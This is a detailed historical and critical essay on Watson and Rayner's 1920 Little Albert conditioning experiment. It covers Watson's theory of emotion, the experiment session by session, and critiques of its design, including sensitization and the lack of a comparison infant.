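# Watson and Rayner's Little Albert experiment and its disputed legacy

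## Watson's theory of emotion and the basics of conditioning

In the Little Albert experiment, the American psychologist John B. Watson and his collaborator Rosalie Rayner, at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, tried to create a fear in a healthy infant. In *Conditioned Emotional Reactions*, Watson and Rayner (1920) reported that they showed a white rat to a boy they called Albert B. and struck a steel bar behind his head. After they had done this several times, he began to cry and crawl away when he saw the rat. Other furry things then upset him too, and Watson and Rayner concluded that people acquire many of their emotions through this kind of conditioning.

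### Classical conditioning

Classical conditioning is also called Pavlovian conditioning, after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who studied it in the salivation of dogs. It starts with a response that a stimulus already triggers automatically. On the standard account, given in a psychology textbook from Macmillan, the procedure gives this existing response a new trigger and creates no new behaviour.

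In *Studies in Infant Psychology* (1921), Watson and Watson (Rayner had by then married Watson) explained conditioning to general readers with a simple example. A person rests his palm on a metal plate and his middle finger on a metal bar. When the experimenter sends an electric current through the hand, the finger jerks up. At first, the sight of a coloured object does not make the finger move. But if the experimenter repeatedly shows the object at the moment of the shock, the finger sometimes jerks at the sight of the object alone. With enough training, it does so every time.

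The shock in this example is the *unconditioned stimulus*, a stimulus that produces a reaction without prior learning. The coloured object is the *conditioned stimulus*, which produces the reaction only after it has accompanied the shock. Each presentation of the two together is a *pairing*. In Albert's case the clang of the steel bar was the unconditioned stimulus and the rat was the conditioned stimulus. Watson and Rayner used the term "joint stimulation" for what later psychologists call pairing, and they called the result a *conditioned emotional reaction*.

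Once training has begun, the finger may also jerk at an object of a different colour that was never paired with a shock. This spread of a learned response to things outside the training is called *generalization*, though Watson and Rayner called it "transfer". If the experimenter keeps showing the original object without the shock, the jerk weakens, which is called *extinction*. Testing the object by itself may therefore weaken the learning a little, even though such tests are needed to find out what the person has learned.

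*Sensitization* is hard to distinguish from conditioning. Someone who has just had several shocks may be jumpy in general, and his finger may twitch at the coloured object, or at a slammed door, although he has learned nothing about either. Because a single twitch could come from either process, distinguishing them requires a comparison with subjects who receive the same two stimuli separately. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, describe a well-known case in which Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc on a wall and then gave pigeons grain, whether or not the birds did anything. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the lit disc at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between the 20th and the 40th. Birds that received the light and the grain unpaired, or the grain first, did not reliably peck. The pecking therefore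 depended on the order and timing of the two events, and excitement about food could not explain it. Watson and Rayner tested only one child and had no comparison of this kind.

The pigeons also show how much the theory of conditioning has changed since 1920. Watson thought of the conditioned stimulus as a substitute for the original stimulus that comes to produce the same reaction. Lewon and Domjan reject this "stimulus substitution" as a general account, and they consider pairing in time too simple an explanation. Conditioning can produce movements directed at the conditioned stimulus, such as the pigeons' pecking, and motivational or emotional states that alter what an animal does next. This modern view is more favorable to Watson than the old textbook one because it places a whole fear reaction, including crawling, well within the range of what conditioning might produce. It does not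 establish that conditioning produced such a reaction in Albert.

### Three inborn emotions

In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913), Watson declared psychology an objective natural science whose goal was to predict and control behaviour, with no essential role for introspection, the examination of one's own mental states. He seems to have become interested in conditioned responses only in late 1914. According to Harris's historical study *Whatever Happened to Little Albert?* (1979), he read a French edition of *Objective Psychology* by the Russian researcher Bekhterev that year. A year later he made conditioning central to his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, though his experience of it was limited to this reading and a few simple studies with his student Karl Lashley. In 1916 he published two articles proposing that phobias, tics and hysterical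 symptoms could be understood as products of conditioning. He had thus proposed his explanation of phobias about four years before he published the case of Albert, the only child in whom he claimed to have produced a fear.

Watson and J. J. B. Morgan published the theory behind the experiment in a 1917 article. They had applied a small number of stimuli to newborn infants, noted the infants' reactions, and concluded that humans are born with three emotions, which they named fear, rage and love. The table combines Dashiell's summary of their findings, in *Are There Any Native Emotions?* (1928), with Watson and Watson's fuller description.

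| Emotion | What calls it out | What the infant does |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | A loud noise; sudden loss of support; a jolt or push | Catches its breath, clutches with its hands, shuts its eyes, puckers its lips, cries |
| Rage | Hampering of the head, arms or legs | Stiffens, slashes about with its arms, holds its breath, screams |
| Love | Stroking, patting, rocking, tickling | Stops crying, smiles, gurgles, coos |

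Watson and Watson reported that very slight triggers could bring on rage, such as a weight of no more than an ounce hung to hold up a baby's arms, or being dressed in winter clothes. The evidence was uneven across the three emotions. They conceded that their observations of love were "incidental rather than directly experimental" because convention hindered its study.

If the list is complete, adult emotions need further explanation, because adults also fear the dark, snakes, mice and deep water, and lose their tempers at the sight of certain people. Watson and Morgan proposed that these reactions are conditioned. In ordinary life, harmless things often occur together with the few stimuli that provoke emotion from birth, and come to provoke the same emotion themselves. Watson and Watson gave examples. A child who has slept for years without a light may come to fear darkness after a door slams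 or thunder breaks in the night. A baby whose nurse dresses it roughly may fly into a rage at the sight of her. A young man may be stirred by a glimpse of a bonnet once he has learned whose it is.

Noise frightened Albert, but removal of support, the other main stimulus for fear, did not. When he was almost nine months old, Watson and Rayner repeatedly dropped him and jerked the blanket he lay on, and saw no fear. They noted that the same treatment does frighten younger children, but did not say at what age it stops doing so. A year later, Watson and Watson contradicted this report by listing removal of support among the things Albert feared. The noise came from blows on a bar. Albert started and caught his breath at the first blow, his lips trembled at the second, and he burst out crying at the third.

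### What Watson meant by "emotion"

Watson defined an emotion as only a set of bodily responses to certain stimuli, so readers who take "fear" in its everyday sense will misread the experiment. Reese (2013), in *Influences of John B. Watson's Behaviorism on Child Psychology*, points out that Watson expected most of these responses to be internal, in the viscera and glands, and the rest to be visible movements of the eyes, limbs and trunk. Watson and Morgan had adopted the familiar names for emotions with some hesitation and were willing to speak of "reaction states X, Y, and Z" instead.

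On this view, a learned emotion is a lasting readiness to react in certain ways. "Albert fears the rat" means that he will whimper, draw back and so on when the rat appears, which can be true even while he is asleep or playing with his blocks. Watson and Watson described such fears as remaining in the child's "reaction system", where they might limit what he would handle and even affect his later choice of work.

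Watson's account leaves out what the child felt. Watson and Watson wrote that they made "no effort to read into the mind of the child". They went further with conditioning, denying that it involved any reasoning or association of ideas, on the ground that experimenters can condition very simple animals. That inference seems too quick, because even if a simple animal learns without expecting anything, an eleven-month-old child who has learned by the same procedure may still expect the noise when he sees the rat. Watson's definition lets him set such questions aside without answering them, and nothing in the experiment could show what being afraid was like for Albert.

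Even if one accepts the definition, it raises a difficulty, because it requires the three patterns to differ enough that an observer could tell fear from rage by watching. Dashiell challenged this with a study by Sherman, who filmed infants less than twelve days old reacting to being dropped, to restraint, to a needle and to a delayed feeding. Graduate students in psychology who saw the whole film mostly gave the expected names. For dropping, they made 27 judgments of "fear" and 4 of "anger". Others, who saw the film with the stimulus cut out, made 5 judgments of "fear" and 14 of "anger" for the same reaction. The students appear to have been naming the situation at least as much as the behaviour. A child of eleven months, who can crawl away from a thing, gives an observer more evidence than a newborn does. But Watson and Morgan knew which stimulus they had applied whenever they named a reaction,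 and so did Watson and Rayner when they recorded Albert's.

### The nursery and the prediction of 1919

To test the theory, Watson needed infants whom nobody had yet frightened, and he found them at the Harriet Lane Home for Invalid Children, a hospital at Johns Hopkins. The hospital employed wet nurses, women who breastfed other mothers' babies, and their own healthy infants grew up there. Albert was one of these infants. Watson and Rayner described him as "stolid and unemotional" and gave this as a main reason for choosing him, since they felt the tests could do him relatively little harm. They admitted to some hesitation, but comforted themselves with the thought that he would pick up similar fears anyway once he left the nursery for an ordinary home.

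Watson and Watson reported tests on six or seven of the wet nurses' infants, aged from about four months to a year, who had never left the hospital buildings or seen an animal. One girl of 165 days reached for a lively black cat with both hands, tried to put a rabbit's ear in her mouth and watched a pigeon flap its wings close to her face. The experimenters also showed these children a dog in a dimly lit room, built a small bonfire in front of them, and finally took them to the zoo. They saw no fear in any child and concluded that children learn their fears of animals and the dark.

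The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because unlearned reactions can first appear well after birth. In the same article, Watson and Watson described several that come and go with age. A newborn can hang by its grip from a rod but loses this ability at around 124 days, and no infant blinks at a passing shadow before about the sixtieth day. A fear of animals could likewise be unlearned but first appear in the second year. The tests do show, more narrowly, that children of Albert's age and upbringing did not normally shrink from a rat or a rabbit.

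Watson had meanwhile published a prediction about how a learned fear would spread. It appeared in May 1919, as Harris recounts, in a long discussion of emotion that drew on the case of a child whom a dog had frightened. Watson argued that infants do not naturally fear animals, but that once one animal has frightened a child, "any moving furry animal thereafter may arouse it". The results from Albert appeared some nine months later. The prediction carries more weight than an explanation offered after the results would, and it names the class of things to which the fear should spread. It is cautious, though, because "may" allows for many cases in which the fear does not spread. It also covers the rabbit and the dog that Watson and Rayner later showed to Albert, but not the fur coat, the cotton wool or the Santa Claus mask, which are not moving animals. The prediction also shows that Watson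 began the tests with a definite idea of what he would see.

### The quarrel with Freud

The paper's ambition is clearest in its last two pages, where Watson and Rayner discussed Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. They found little in their results that conflicted with his ideas in general, and like him they traced adult troubles to early childhood. But they rejected the Freudian view, as they understood it, that sex (or "love" in Watson's broad sense) is the principal emotion through which early experience distorts a personality. They held that fear is just as primitive, is part of human nature from birth, and gets none of its force from love.

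Watson and Rayner joked that in twenty years a psychoanalyst treating Albert for his fear of sealskin coats would draw out of him a dream about being scolded at the age of three for sexual curiosity about his mother. If the analyst was persuasive enough, Albert would accept this as the origin of his fear, which had actually been conditioned with the noise of a struck steel bar. They then suggested that many phobias are probably conditioned emotional reactions, acquired either directly or by transfer from another object.

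The case has some force against the claim that every phobia must have a sexual root, because one fear with another origin would refute that claim. It gives much less support to the claim that conditioning explains patients' phobias. Producing a fear in a laboratory with a loud noise does not show how often patients' phobias arise in a similar way, and Watson and Rayner accepted that a scolding like the one in their joke might condition a fear in another child. The joke also assumes that Albert's fear would last twenty years, though they had followed it for only one month.

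Their experimental questions were more modest. With a noise that reliably upset Albert, they set out to answer four:

1. Can an experimenter condition a child to fear an animal, such as a white rat, by showing it and striking a steel bar at the same time?
2. If so, will the fear transfer to other animals or objects?
3. What effect does time have on such a reaction?
4. If the reaction has not died out after a reasonable period, what laboratory methods could remove it? (Albert left the hospital before they had tried any.)

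## The experiment session by session

Watson and Rayner published their laboratory notes on Albert almost trial by trial for each of six days, giving his ages but no dates. Beck, Levinson and Irons (2009), in *Finding Little Albert*, estimated the dates from Watson's letters to the president of Johns Hopkins about money for film. They put the first session between 28 November and 12 December 1919, and the last between 23 March and 6 April 1920. The journal issue containing the paper is dated February 1920, before the estimated last session, but they found signs that the issue came out late. The earliest library receipt stamp they could trace reads 23 August 1920, though the year may be 1921.

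Albert had only a short trip to Watson's laboratory, which was in the Phipps Clinic, next to the Harriet Lane Home and connected to it by a corridor. Until partway through the fifth session, the experimenters worked with Albert on a mattress on a table, in what they called a "small, well-lighted dark-room".

| Age | Room | Pairings with the noise | Shown without the noise | Reactions, in the words of Watson and Rayner |
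|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months 26 days | Small dark-room | None (three blows on the bar with no animal) | Rat, rabbit, dog, monkey, masks, cotton wool, burning newspapers | Objects: "manipulation"; third blow: "a sudden crying fit" |
| 11 months 3 days | Small dark-room | Rat, 2 | The "regular emotional tests", before the pairings | First pairing: "jumped violently"; second: "began to whimper" |
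| 11 months 10 days | Small dark-room | Rat, 5 | Rat, 3 times; blocks | Rat at the start: "tentative reaching movements"; rat at the end: "began to cry" |
| 11 months 15 days | Small dark-room | None | Rat, twice; rabbit; dog; seal coat; cotton wool; three people's hair; Santa Claus mask; blocks | Rat: "whimpered immediately"; rabbit: "burst into tears"; dog: "shrank back"; coat: "began to fret"; mask: "pronouncedly negative" |
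| 11 months 20 days | Small dark-room, then lecture room | Rat, 2 (one in each room); rabbit, 1; dog, 1 | Rat, 7 times; rabbit; dog; blocks | Rat, small room: "no crying"; rabbit, lecture room: "fear reaction slight"; dog, after barking: "broke into a wail" |
| 12 months 21 days | Not stated | None | Santa Claus mask; seal coat; rat; rabbit; dog; blocks | Mask: "whimpered and cried"; rat: "began to fret"; rabbit: "no avoiding reactions at first"; dog: "began to cry" |

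### The baseline and the steel bar

When Albert was about nine months old, Watson and Rayner suddenly showed him a series of things he had never seen before. Four were live animals: the white rat, a monkey, a dog and a rabbit. The others were burning newspapers, cotton wool and several masks, only some of which had hair. Most often he reached out and handled them. They reported that he never showed fear, that he "practically never cried", and that his mother and the hospital attendants had never seen him afraid or in a rage. Their list of objects ends in "etc." and does not mention a fur coat or anybody's hair, both of which they used in later tests.

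They also filmed him, and Watson released the footage in 1923 as part of *The Experimental Investigation of Babies*. In the film Albert also encounters blocks, a marble and a crayon, and he looks curious and somewhat phlegmatic throughout. Beck and colleagues compared the film with the paper and concluded that he was filmed at 8 months 26 days, the age at which he first heard the steel bar.

The bar was four feet long and three-quarters of an inch thick, and it hung free so that it would ring. One experimenter, evidently Rayner, moved her hand to hold Albert's gaze while the other stood behind him and hit the bar with a hammer. The third blow was the first thing in the laboratory to make him cry. In their 1921 article, Watson and Watson added that he also turned to one side and crawled away as fast as he could, but the 1920 notes record only the crying.

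A little over two months then passed. Beck and colleagues could not explain the delay, only part of which fell during the university's Christmas vacation. When Albert was 11 months 3 days old, Watson and Rayner repeated the regular emotional tests before they began the conditioning, and saw "not the slightest sign" of fear. They did not list the test objects again in their report.

### Seven pairings with the rat

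Watson and Rayner suddenly took the rat out of a basket and showed it to Albert, who began to reach for it with his left hand. Just as he touched it, one of them struck the bar right behind his head. He jumped violently, fell forward and buried his face in the mattress, but did not cry. When his right hand touched the rat, they struck the bar again. He jumped and fell forward again, and this time he whimpered. They then stopped for a week "in order not to disturb the child too seriously".

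When Watson and Rayner brought Albert back at 11 months 10 days, they first presented the rat without the noise. He stared at it but did not reach for it. They moved it nearer, and he tentatively put out his right hand. When the rat nosed his left hand, he pulled the hand away at once. He then stretched his left forefinger towards the rat's head but drew it back before touching it. They took this caution as a sign that the first two pairings had had some effect.

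Next the experimenters gave Albert his wooden blocks to see whether the training had affected his response to those too, and he picked them up, dropped them and pounded them as usual. For the rest of the study, they gave him the blocks frequently, both to test his general emotional state and "to quiet him", and put them out of sight during conditioning. Many of his encounters with the animals therefore came just after he had been playing with a favourite toy.

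Three pairings followed in a row. Each time Albert fell to his right side but did not cry. Shown the rat alone, he puckered his face, whimpered and pulled his body sharply away to the left. Two more pairings made him whimper and then cry. When the experimenters showed him the rat alone again, he began to cry immediately. He turned to the left, fell over, got up on all fours and crawled away so fast that they barely caught him before the edge of the table.

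Watson and Rayner considered this as convincing a case of a "completely conditioned fear response" as one could imagine in theory. They thought a louder noise or a more complex clang might have produced it in fewer pairings, and said they were already running experiments on which sounds work best.

In stating their question, Watson and Rayner proposed to strike the bar at the same moment they showed Albert the rat. But on the first day the noise came when Albert touched the rat, after he had seen it and reached for it, and Watson and Watson later described this as the plan. (A noise that follows a touch may also punish reaching, which makes it harder to interpret the results as pure Pavlovian conditioning.) For the five pairings of the second session, the notes record only "joint stimulation", or the same reaction again, and do not give the exact moment of the noise. In later pairings the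 timing varied: the experimenters struck the bar as they placed the rat on Albert's hand, while he was fingering the rabbit's fur, as the dog touched him and, on the last occasion, just as they presented the rat.

### Other animals, a coat and a mask

Five days later, when Albert was 11 months 15 days old, Watson and Rayner tested whether his fear had transferred to other things, without making the noise that day. He played readily with his blocks, which they took to show that the fear had not spread to the room, the table or the blocks. When he saw the rat, he whimpered, drew back his right hand and turned away. He then played with the blocks again, smiling and gurgling. The next time he saw the rat, he leaned away until he fell over, then scurried off on all fours. They judged that the reaction had carried over "completely" through the five days without tests.

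Albert reacted more strongly to the rabbit than to any of the other new objects. When the experimenters suddenly set it on the mattress, he leaned as far from it as he could, whimpered and burst into tears. When they put it against him, he buried his face in the mattress, then crawled away crying. After an interval they gave him the blocks. Four people noticed that he played with them far more energetically than ever before, lifting them high over his head and slamming them down.

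He shrank from the dog but did not cry at first, and he became quiet when it went out of sight. The experimenters then made the dog approach his head as he lay on the mattress. He straightened up, fell over to the other side, turned his head away and started to cry. A sealskin coat made him withdraw and fret, and when they put it close to him he cried and tried to crawl away. In *Nabywanie reakcji emocjonalnych*, a Polish reconstruction and review of the study, Bąbel, Bajcar and Ziółkowska (2013) point out that the coat was black and the rabbit dark grey or brown, so neither matched the white rat in colour.

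The cotton wool was in a paper package, exposed at the end. The experimenters laid it on Albert's feet, and he kicked it away. When they put his hand on the wool, he pulled back, but without the shock he had shown at the animals and the coat. He then played with the paper while avoiding the wool, and eventually lost some of his dislike of the wool.

The final tests that day were partly improvised. Watson bent down "just in play" and offered Albert his own hair, but the boy's reaction was "completely negative". When two other observers offered theirs, he started playing with it at once. Watson finally brought out a Santa Claus mask, and Albert was negative again. According to Watson and Watson, he had played with the mask on all previous occasions.

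### "Freshening" the reaction

After another five days, when Albert was 11 months 20 days old, his fear had weakened. When he saw the rat, he bent away to the left and followed it with his eyes but did not cry, and Watson and Rayner judged the response "much less marked" than before. They decided to "freshen up the reaction" and struck the bar as they put the rat on his hand. He reacted violently. When they showed him the rat alone, he fell over to the left at once, still without crying. On the next showing he started to crawl away from it and, "strange to say", began to gurgle and coo, which Watson classed as signs of love, one of the emotions he considered inborn.

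Albert also leaned away from the rabbit and whimpered, but less violently than five days earlier. The experimenters wanted to test whether his fears would appear in very different surroundings. Before moving him, they decided to freshen his reactions to the rabbit and the dog as well, although they had never paired either animal with the noise. They left the rabbit on his knees for a long time, until he began to feel its fur with his forefingers, and then struck the bar. He reacted with violent fear. He whimpered the next two times they showed him the rabbit, and the second time an urge to handle it was "very evident". They showed him the dog alone, which made him whimper, shake his head and hold his hands away from it, and then struck the bar just as it touched him. After this, Albert's behaviour towards the rabbit and the dog could reflect direct training as well as transfer.

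They immediately took him to the laboratory's large lecture room and put him on a table in the middle, under a skylight, with four people present. His reactions there were weaker at first. He held his hands up and away from the rat but showed no sudden fear. He turned aside from the rabbit and kept his face away, but the reaction "was never pronounced". Only the dog made him cry. When they showed him the rat again, they saw a "slight negative reaction" and decided to freshen this one too. Albert jumped violently at the new clang but did not cry.

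The extra pairing did not take effect at once. When Watson and Rayner next showed Albert the rat, he stayed calm until they moved it nearer, then drew back, raised his hands and whimpered. After he played with his blocks, the rat produced a "pronounced withdrawal". He also whimpered at the rabbit, held his arms high and fell backwards, and someone had to catch him.

Watson and Rayner presented the dog last. Albert held his hands over his head and caught his breath but did not cry. Then the dog, which had been silent, barked three times about six inches from his face. He fell over and wailed until they removed it. Watson and Rayner remarked that the barking also produced "a marked fear response in the adult observers". They had not planned the barking and did not count it as a pairing, but it was the second loud, frightening noise Albert had heard with the dog present.

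### Counting the pairings

According to the notes, Albert received eleven pairings in all, nine of them with the rat. He received two with the rat at 11 months 3 days and five at 11 months 10 days. Watson and Rayner also gave this subtotal of seven, as do the summaries by Harris and by Bąbel and colleagues. At 11 months 20 days he received four more: one each with the rat, the rabbit and the dog in the small room, and another with the rat in the lecture room.

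A title card in Watson's film, which HuffPost quotes in full, gives a lower figure for the first stage, attributing the fear of the rat to "six combined stimulations". In the first two sessions, the experimenters showed Albert the rat alone after two, five and seven pairings, but not after six, so the card probably contains a mistake.

Watson and Rayner showed Albert the rat without the noise twelve times between the first pairing and the end of the lecture-room session. The decline that led them to freshen his reactions may therefore have been partly extinction, though the passing of five days or a change in his mood could also have contributed.

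### The test after a month

Watson and Rayner next waited 31 days to see how long the reactions would last. They would have preferred a longer interval, but Albert was about to leave the hospital. During the month he kept to his nursery routine and had no emotional tests. He still came to the laboratory once a week for tests of handedness, imitation and general development, so the place and probably the people remained familiar.

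When Albert was 12 months 21 days old, Watson and Rayner used much more physical contact than before. When they showed him the Santa Claus mask, he drew back, gurgled and slapped at it without touching it. They forced his hand onto it three times. He whimpered and cried each time, and finally cried at the sight of it. They then brought up the sealskin coat, which they had never paired with the noise. He wrinkled his nose, withdrew both hands and whimpered, but then reached towards it with his left hand before drawing back. When his hand brushed the coat by accident, he cried at once and nodded his head in a peculiar way they had not seen before. They laid the coat in his lap, and he pushed at it with his feet while keeping his hands off it.

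Albert reacted more mildly to the rat than he had at the end of the second session. He let it crawl towards him and sat very still, watching it. When it touched his hand, he pulled the hand away and leaned back as far as he could, but did not cry. The experimenters put the rat on his arm, and he began to fret. They let it crawl against his chest, and he covered his eyes with both hands.

Albert did not avoid the rabbit at first. After a few seconds he puckered his face, nodded, looked intently at the experimenter and began to push the animal away with his feet, wailing "da da" as it came nearer. About a minute later he slowly reached out, touched its ear and handled it. When the experimenters set it in his lap again, he fretted, reached out, touched it and shuddered. The experimenter laid Albert's left hand on the rabbit's back, but he snatched it away and sucked his thumb. When they put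 the rabbit in his lap once more, he cried and hid his face.

The dog was very active that day, and Albert stared at it for a few seconds before it made him cry. When the experimenters pushed it closer, he sat motionless and then cried again with his hands over his face. They gave him his blocks twice during the session, and he played with them normally both times. The notes include no test with cotton wool or anyone's hair that day.

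### The thumb

At the end of the paper, under incidental observations, Watson and Rayner reported that Albert put his thumb in his mouth whenever he was close to tears or generally upset. Once it was there, they wrote, he became "impervious" to the things that frightened him. While filming this last session, they had to take the thumb out "again and again" before they could obtain the conditioned response.

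Watson and Rayner's notes for the day mention Albert's thumb only once, in the test with the rabbit, and never say that they removed it from his mouth. A reader cannot tell which reactions came after they did so, or how Albert would have behaved if they had let him suck it. At least some of the fear they recorded after a month was fear that he could stop by sucking his thumb. They noted that he sucked it only when something had upset him, and that he stopped at once when they offered him his blocks.

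Watson and Rayner were more interested in the theory of the habit. They had seen something similar in another experiment, in which they slightly restrained the arms of infants under ten days old. The babies often cried and thrashed in apparent rage, but stopped crying if a finger got into the mouth. Since Watson counted touching the lips among the stimuli for love, they inferred that an infant under the influence of love stimuli does not respond to any others. They used this to challenge Freud, who had treated stimulation of the erogenous zones, the sexually sensitive parts of the body, as the expression of an original search for pleasure. They suggested it might be better described as a compensatory and often conditioned device for blocking fear, rage and unpleasant stimulation.

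### What Watson and Rayner concluded

Watson and Rayner were fairly cautious about transfer. They wrote that it "would seem" that emotional transfers do take place, and that a single conditioned reaction may give rise to a very large number of them. They conceded that they had no way to find out how many transfers had occurred in Albert.

Watson and Rayner were more confident about persistence. They thought the last session showed "conclusively" that both direct and transferred reactions last for more than a month, with some loss of intensity. They then made the much larger claim that such reactions "persist and modify personality throughout life". They thought Albert's placid temperament had weakened the reactions, which would probably have lasted the month unchanged in an emotionally unstable child.

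Watson and Rayner hedged this claim in two places. They admitted that their belief that the fears would persist indefinitely at home was "possibly not very well grounded", and allowed that an accidental remedy might end them. On the last page they considered that early conditioned reactions might persist only in people who are "constitutionally inferior", by which they meant innately weak. That fits badly with their description of Albert as exceptionally healthy and stable, and they did not try to resolve the conflict.

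Their fourth question, how to remove a conditioned fear, went unanswered because Albert left the hospital on the day of the last test. Watson and Rayner called this unfortunate and wrote that it had denied them the opportunity. But as Harris points out, by their own account they had known a month in advance when he would leave. They listed four methods that they would have tried:

1. They would have confronted Albert with the frightening objects again and again, in the hope that he would get used to them.
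2. They would have shown him an object while stimulating his erogenous zones, starting with the lips, then the nipples and, "as a final resort", the sex organs.
3. They would have fed him candy or other food just as the animal appeared, which would have required control over what he ate.
4. They would have built up "constructive" activities around the object, by getting him to imitate others and by moving his hand through the motions of handling it.

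The first method is essentially extinction. The second and third would have attached a new response to the same object by pairing it with something pleasant instead of the noise used earlier. Bąbel and colleagues recount that Mary Cover Jones used three of the four methods a few years later, when she treated the fears of another boy, Peter, under Watson's guidance.

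## Whether Albert learned to fear the rat

Watson and Rayner concluded without qualification that Albert had learned to fear the rat, and many researchers still accept that conclusion. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats*, a recent experimental paper, credits them with demonstrating that fear "can be rapidly learned" by an infant. (It gives Albert's age as nine months, but he was eleven months old when the training began.) Vervliet and Boddez titled the first part of their article for the study's centenary "How Little Albert became afraid of rats".

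Others doubt that Albert learned to fear the rat. Harris placed the data among "interesting but uninterpretable results". *Correcting the Record on Watson, Rayner and Little Albert* (Powell, Digdon and colleagues, 2014) suggests that Watson and Rayner may have greatly exaggerated how well their procedure worked. It cites Harris, as well as Samelson's 1980 article *J. B. Watson's Little Albert, Cyril Burt's Twins, and the Need for a Critical Science*. Beck and colleagues also name Paul and Blumenthal (1989) among the critics of the study's rigour.

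Harris mostly criticizes the experiment's design. Watson and Rayner had one subject, relied on subjective descriptions, followed Albert up too briefly and mixed two kinds of training. He thinks they must have seen these flaws themselves. The psychologist Alan Fridlund, whom Kimberly Olson quotes in *Why the Little Albert Experiment Could Never Happen Today*, also finds the controls inadequate, but adds that researchers did not refine many of the procedures for demonstrating Pavlovian fear until the 1980s.

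The claim that Albert learned to fear the rat has two parts. The first is that his behaviour towards the rat changed because the experimenters had paired the animal with the noise. The second is that the new behaviour was fear, which needs separate evidence because a child can learn to avoid something without being afraid of it.

### The case for learning

Judged by the notes alone, the case that Albert learned to fear the rat is stronger than Harris's verdict suggests. Albert showed no fear of the rat at almost nine months, and none in the regular tests just before the first pairing. His reaction to the rat alone then grew with the number of pairings. He hesitated after two, whimpered and pulled away after five, and cried and fled after seven. Five days later he whimpered as soon as he saw the rat, although nobody had struck the bar that day. After another five days the reaction had weakened,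 but one new pairing restored it almost to its former strength. Between these tests he played happily with his blocks on the same table, so neither the room nor a bad mood can easily explain why he avoided the rat.

The training also made the rat a good signal for the noise. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* recounts that researchers now emphasize contingency, meaning how much information one event carries about the other, over closeness in time. From the first pairing to the end of the second session, Watson and Rayner showed Albert the rat ten times, seven of them with the noise, and never made the noise without the rat. An infant able to learn associations had a fair chance to learn this one.

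Albert also stopped reaching for the rat. He reached for it readily on the first day of training and tentatively a week later. The notes don't record him reaching for it after the seventh pairing, although he later reached for the rabbit and the fur coat. Loss of interest in a familiar animal could explain why he stopped reaching, but not why he whimpered.

The evidence for a strong reaction is much weaker. Albert was shown the rat alone twelve times before the month's break and, according to the notes, cried once, at the end of the second session and directly after two blows on the bar. On the other occasions he whimpered, leaned away, crawled off or merely kept his hands back, and in the lecture room he twice showed little reaction. At the last test, a month later, he fretted but did not cry at the rat.

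Harris used passages of this kind to challenge behaviour therapists who had cited Albert as a case of phobia, an intense and lasting fear out of proportion to any danger. He suggested that Watson and Rayner might have weakened the reaction by alternating between pairing the rat with the noise and showing it alone. That is a reasonable defence of conditioning in general, but the reaction was still too weak to count as a phobia.

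### Sensitization

Albert heard the steel bar 14 times, three at baseline and eleven during the pairings. Fridlund gives the same total in Olson's article. That many frights could have sensitized him. Psychologists also call this effect pseudoconditioning because it can be mistaken for conditioning without the right comparison.

The second session gives this explanation some support. Albert did not cry at the first three blows that day, but he whimpered at the fourth and cried at the fifth, so his distress at the noise grew over the same few minutes as his distress at the rat. He had just been crying at the noise when the experimenters showed him the rat alone for the last time that day, and in that state he might have cried at other objects too.

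Watson and Rayner relied on the blocks to rule this out, but Harris points out that the blocks were a familiar toy and so not a proper test object. The experimenters also used them to quiet Albert, so they had chosen the thing in the room most likely to cheer him up. A child who shrinks from every stranger may well still cling to a favourite toy. Simply Psychology's *Little Albert Experiment (Watson & Rayner)*, an online guide for students, is therefore too generous in describing the blocks as an important control.

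A fair comparison needed an object as new and lively as the rat, but without fur and never paired with the noise, such as a clockwork toy. General jumpiness would have been a good explanation if Albert had fled from both, but a poor one if he had fled from the rat and grabbed the toy. According to Harris, Watson and Rayner tested no previously neutral object of this kind after the training.

The five-day delay is stronger evidence against sensitization than the blocks are. The immediate effects of a fright should have worn off by then, yet Albert whimpered when he first saw the rat. He also wasn't always jumpy right after a fright, when sensitization should have been strongest. In the small room he played with his blocks straight after the clang that accompanied the dog. In the lecture room the experimenters struck the bar as they showed him the rat, and on the next showing he did not react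 until they brought the animal nearer. These observations count against fear simply carrying over from one fright to the next. But Albert may still have developed a longer-lasting wariness of sudden or strange things, perhaps strongest in the place where the frights had happened.

A modern animal experiment shows why the missing comparison matters. *Indirectly acquired fear memories have distinct, sex-specific molecular signatures* concerns rats that seem to pick up fear from another rat's training. To find out how much of this fear came from the other rat, the researchers put six male rats through the same procedure with no other rat present and no shock. They later measured freezing, the stillness rats show when threatened, while a sound played. Freezing did not differ significantly between these six and six rats that had observed another animal, though with groups this small, the test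 could have missed a real difference. Without the extra group, the researchers might have attributed all of the observers' freezing to learning from a companion, even though a new sound can increase freezing by itself.

The equivalent for Albert would have been a second infant who heard the same number of hammer blows with the rat out of sight, and saw the rat at other times. If that infant had also come to shrink from the rat, Albert's reaction could have been explained without the pairing of rat and noise. Watson and Rayner had access to a handful of wet nurses' infants, so they could in principle have made the comparison, though it would have meant frightening another baby.

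### Growing up, feeling ill and being handled

Babies can also become more fearful just by growing older. Simply Psychology lists maturation among the study's weaknesses, since Albert was 11 months old when the training began and over 12 months old at the end. Maturation seems a weak explanation for the early sessions. Watson and Rayner reported no fear on the day of the first pairing, and a week later Albert's reaction to the rat changed within minutes, which is too fast for development. Maturation is a more plausible explanation for the last test, which took place nearly seven weeks after the last baseline. By then, a placid infant who had accepted everything might have become more cautious without any training.

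A second child from the same nursery, tested on the same days with the same animals but without the noise, would have shown how much caution age alone produces and whether an infant grows tired of seeing the same rat repeatedly.

Albert may have been unwell during some of the filming, and a sick baby is likely to fret more than a well one. Powell and colleagues noticed that his head bobs up and down in places as though he were coughing or sneezing. They thought this footage probably came from the session at 11 months 20 days. Watson and Rayner did not mention a cough, but in the session a month later, which they wrote that they were filming, they recorded repeated nodding of the head. They called the nodding "entirely new" and treated it as part of his reaction to the coat. If the footage comes from that later session, the nodding they took as a sign of emotion may be the same movement that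 looked to later viewers like a cough, but this is only a guess.

The way the experimenters handled Albert is harder to dismiss as an explanation for his distress. They presented things suddenly, put animals on his body, drove the dog towards his head while he was lying down, and pushed his hand onto the mask and the rabbit. Many babies would object to some of this. According to Watson's own theory, holding an infant's arm provokes rage from birth, so forcing Albert's hand onto an object should have upset him whatever the object was.

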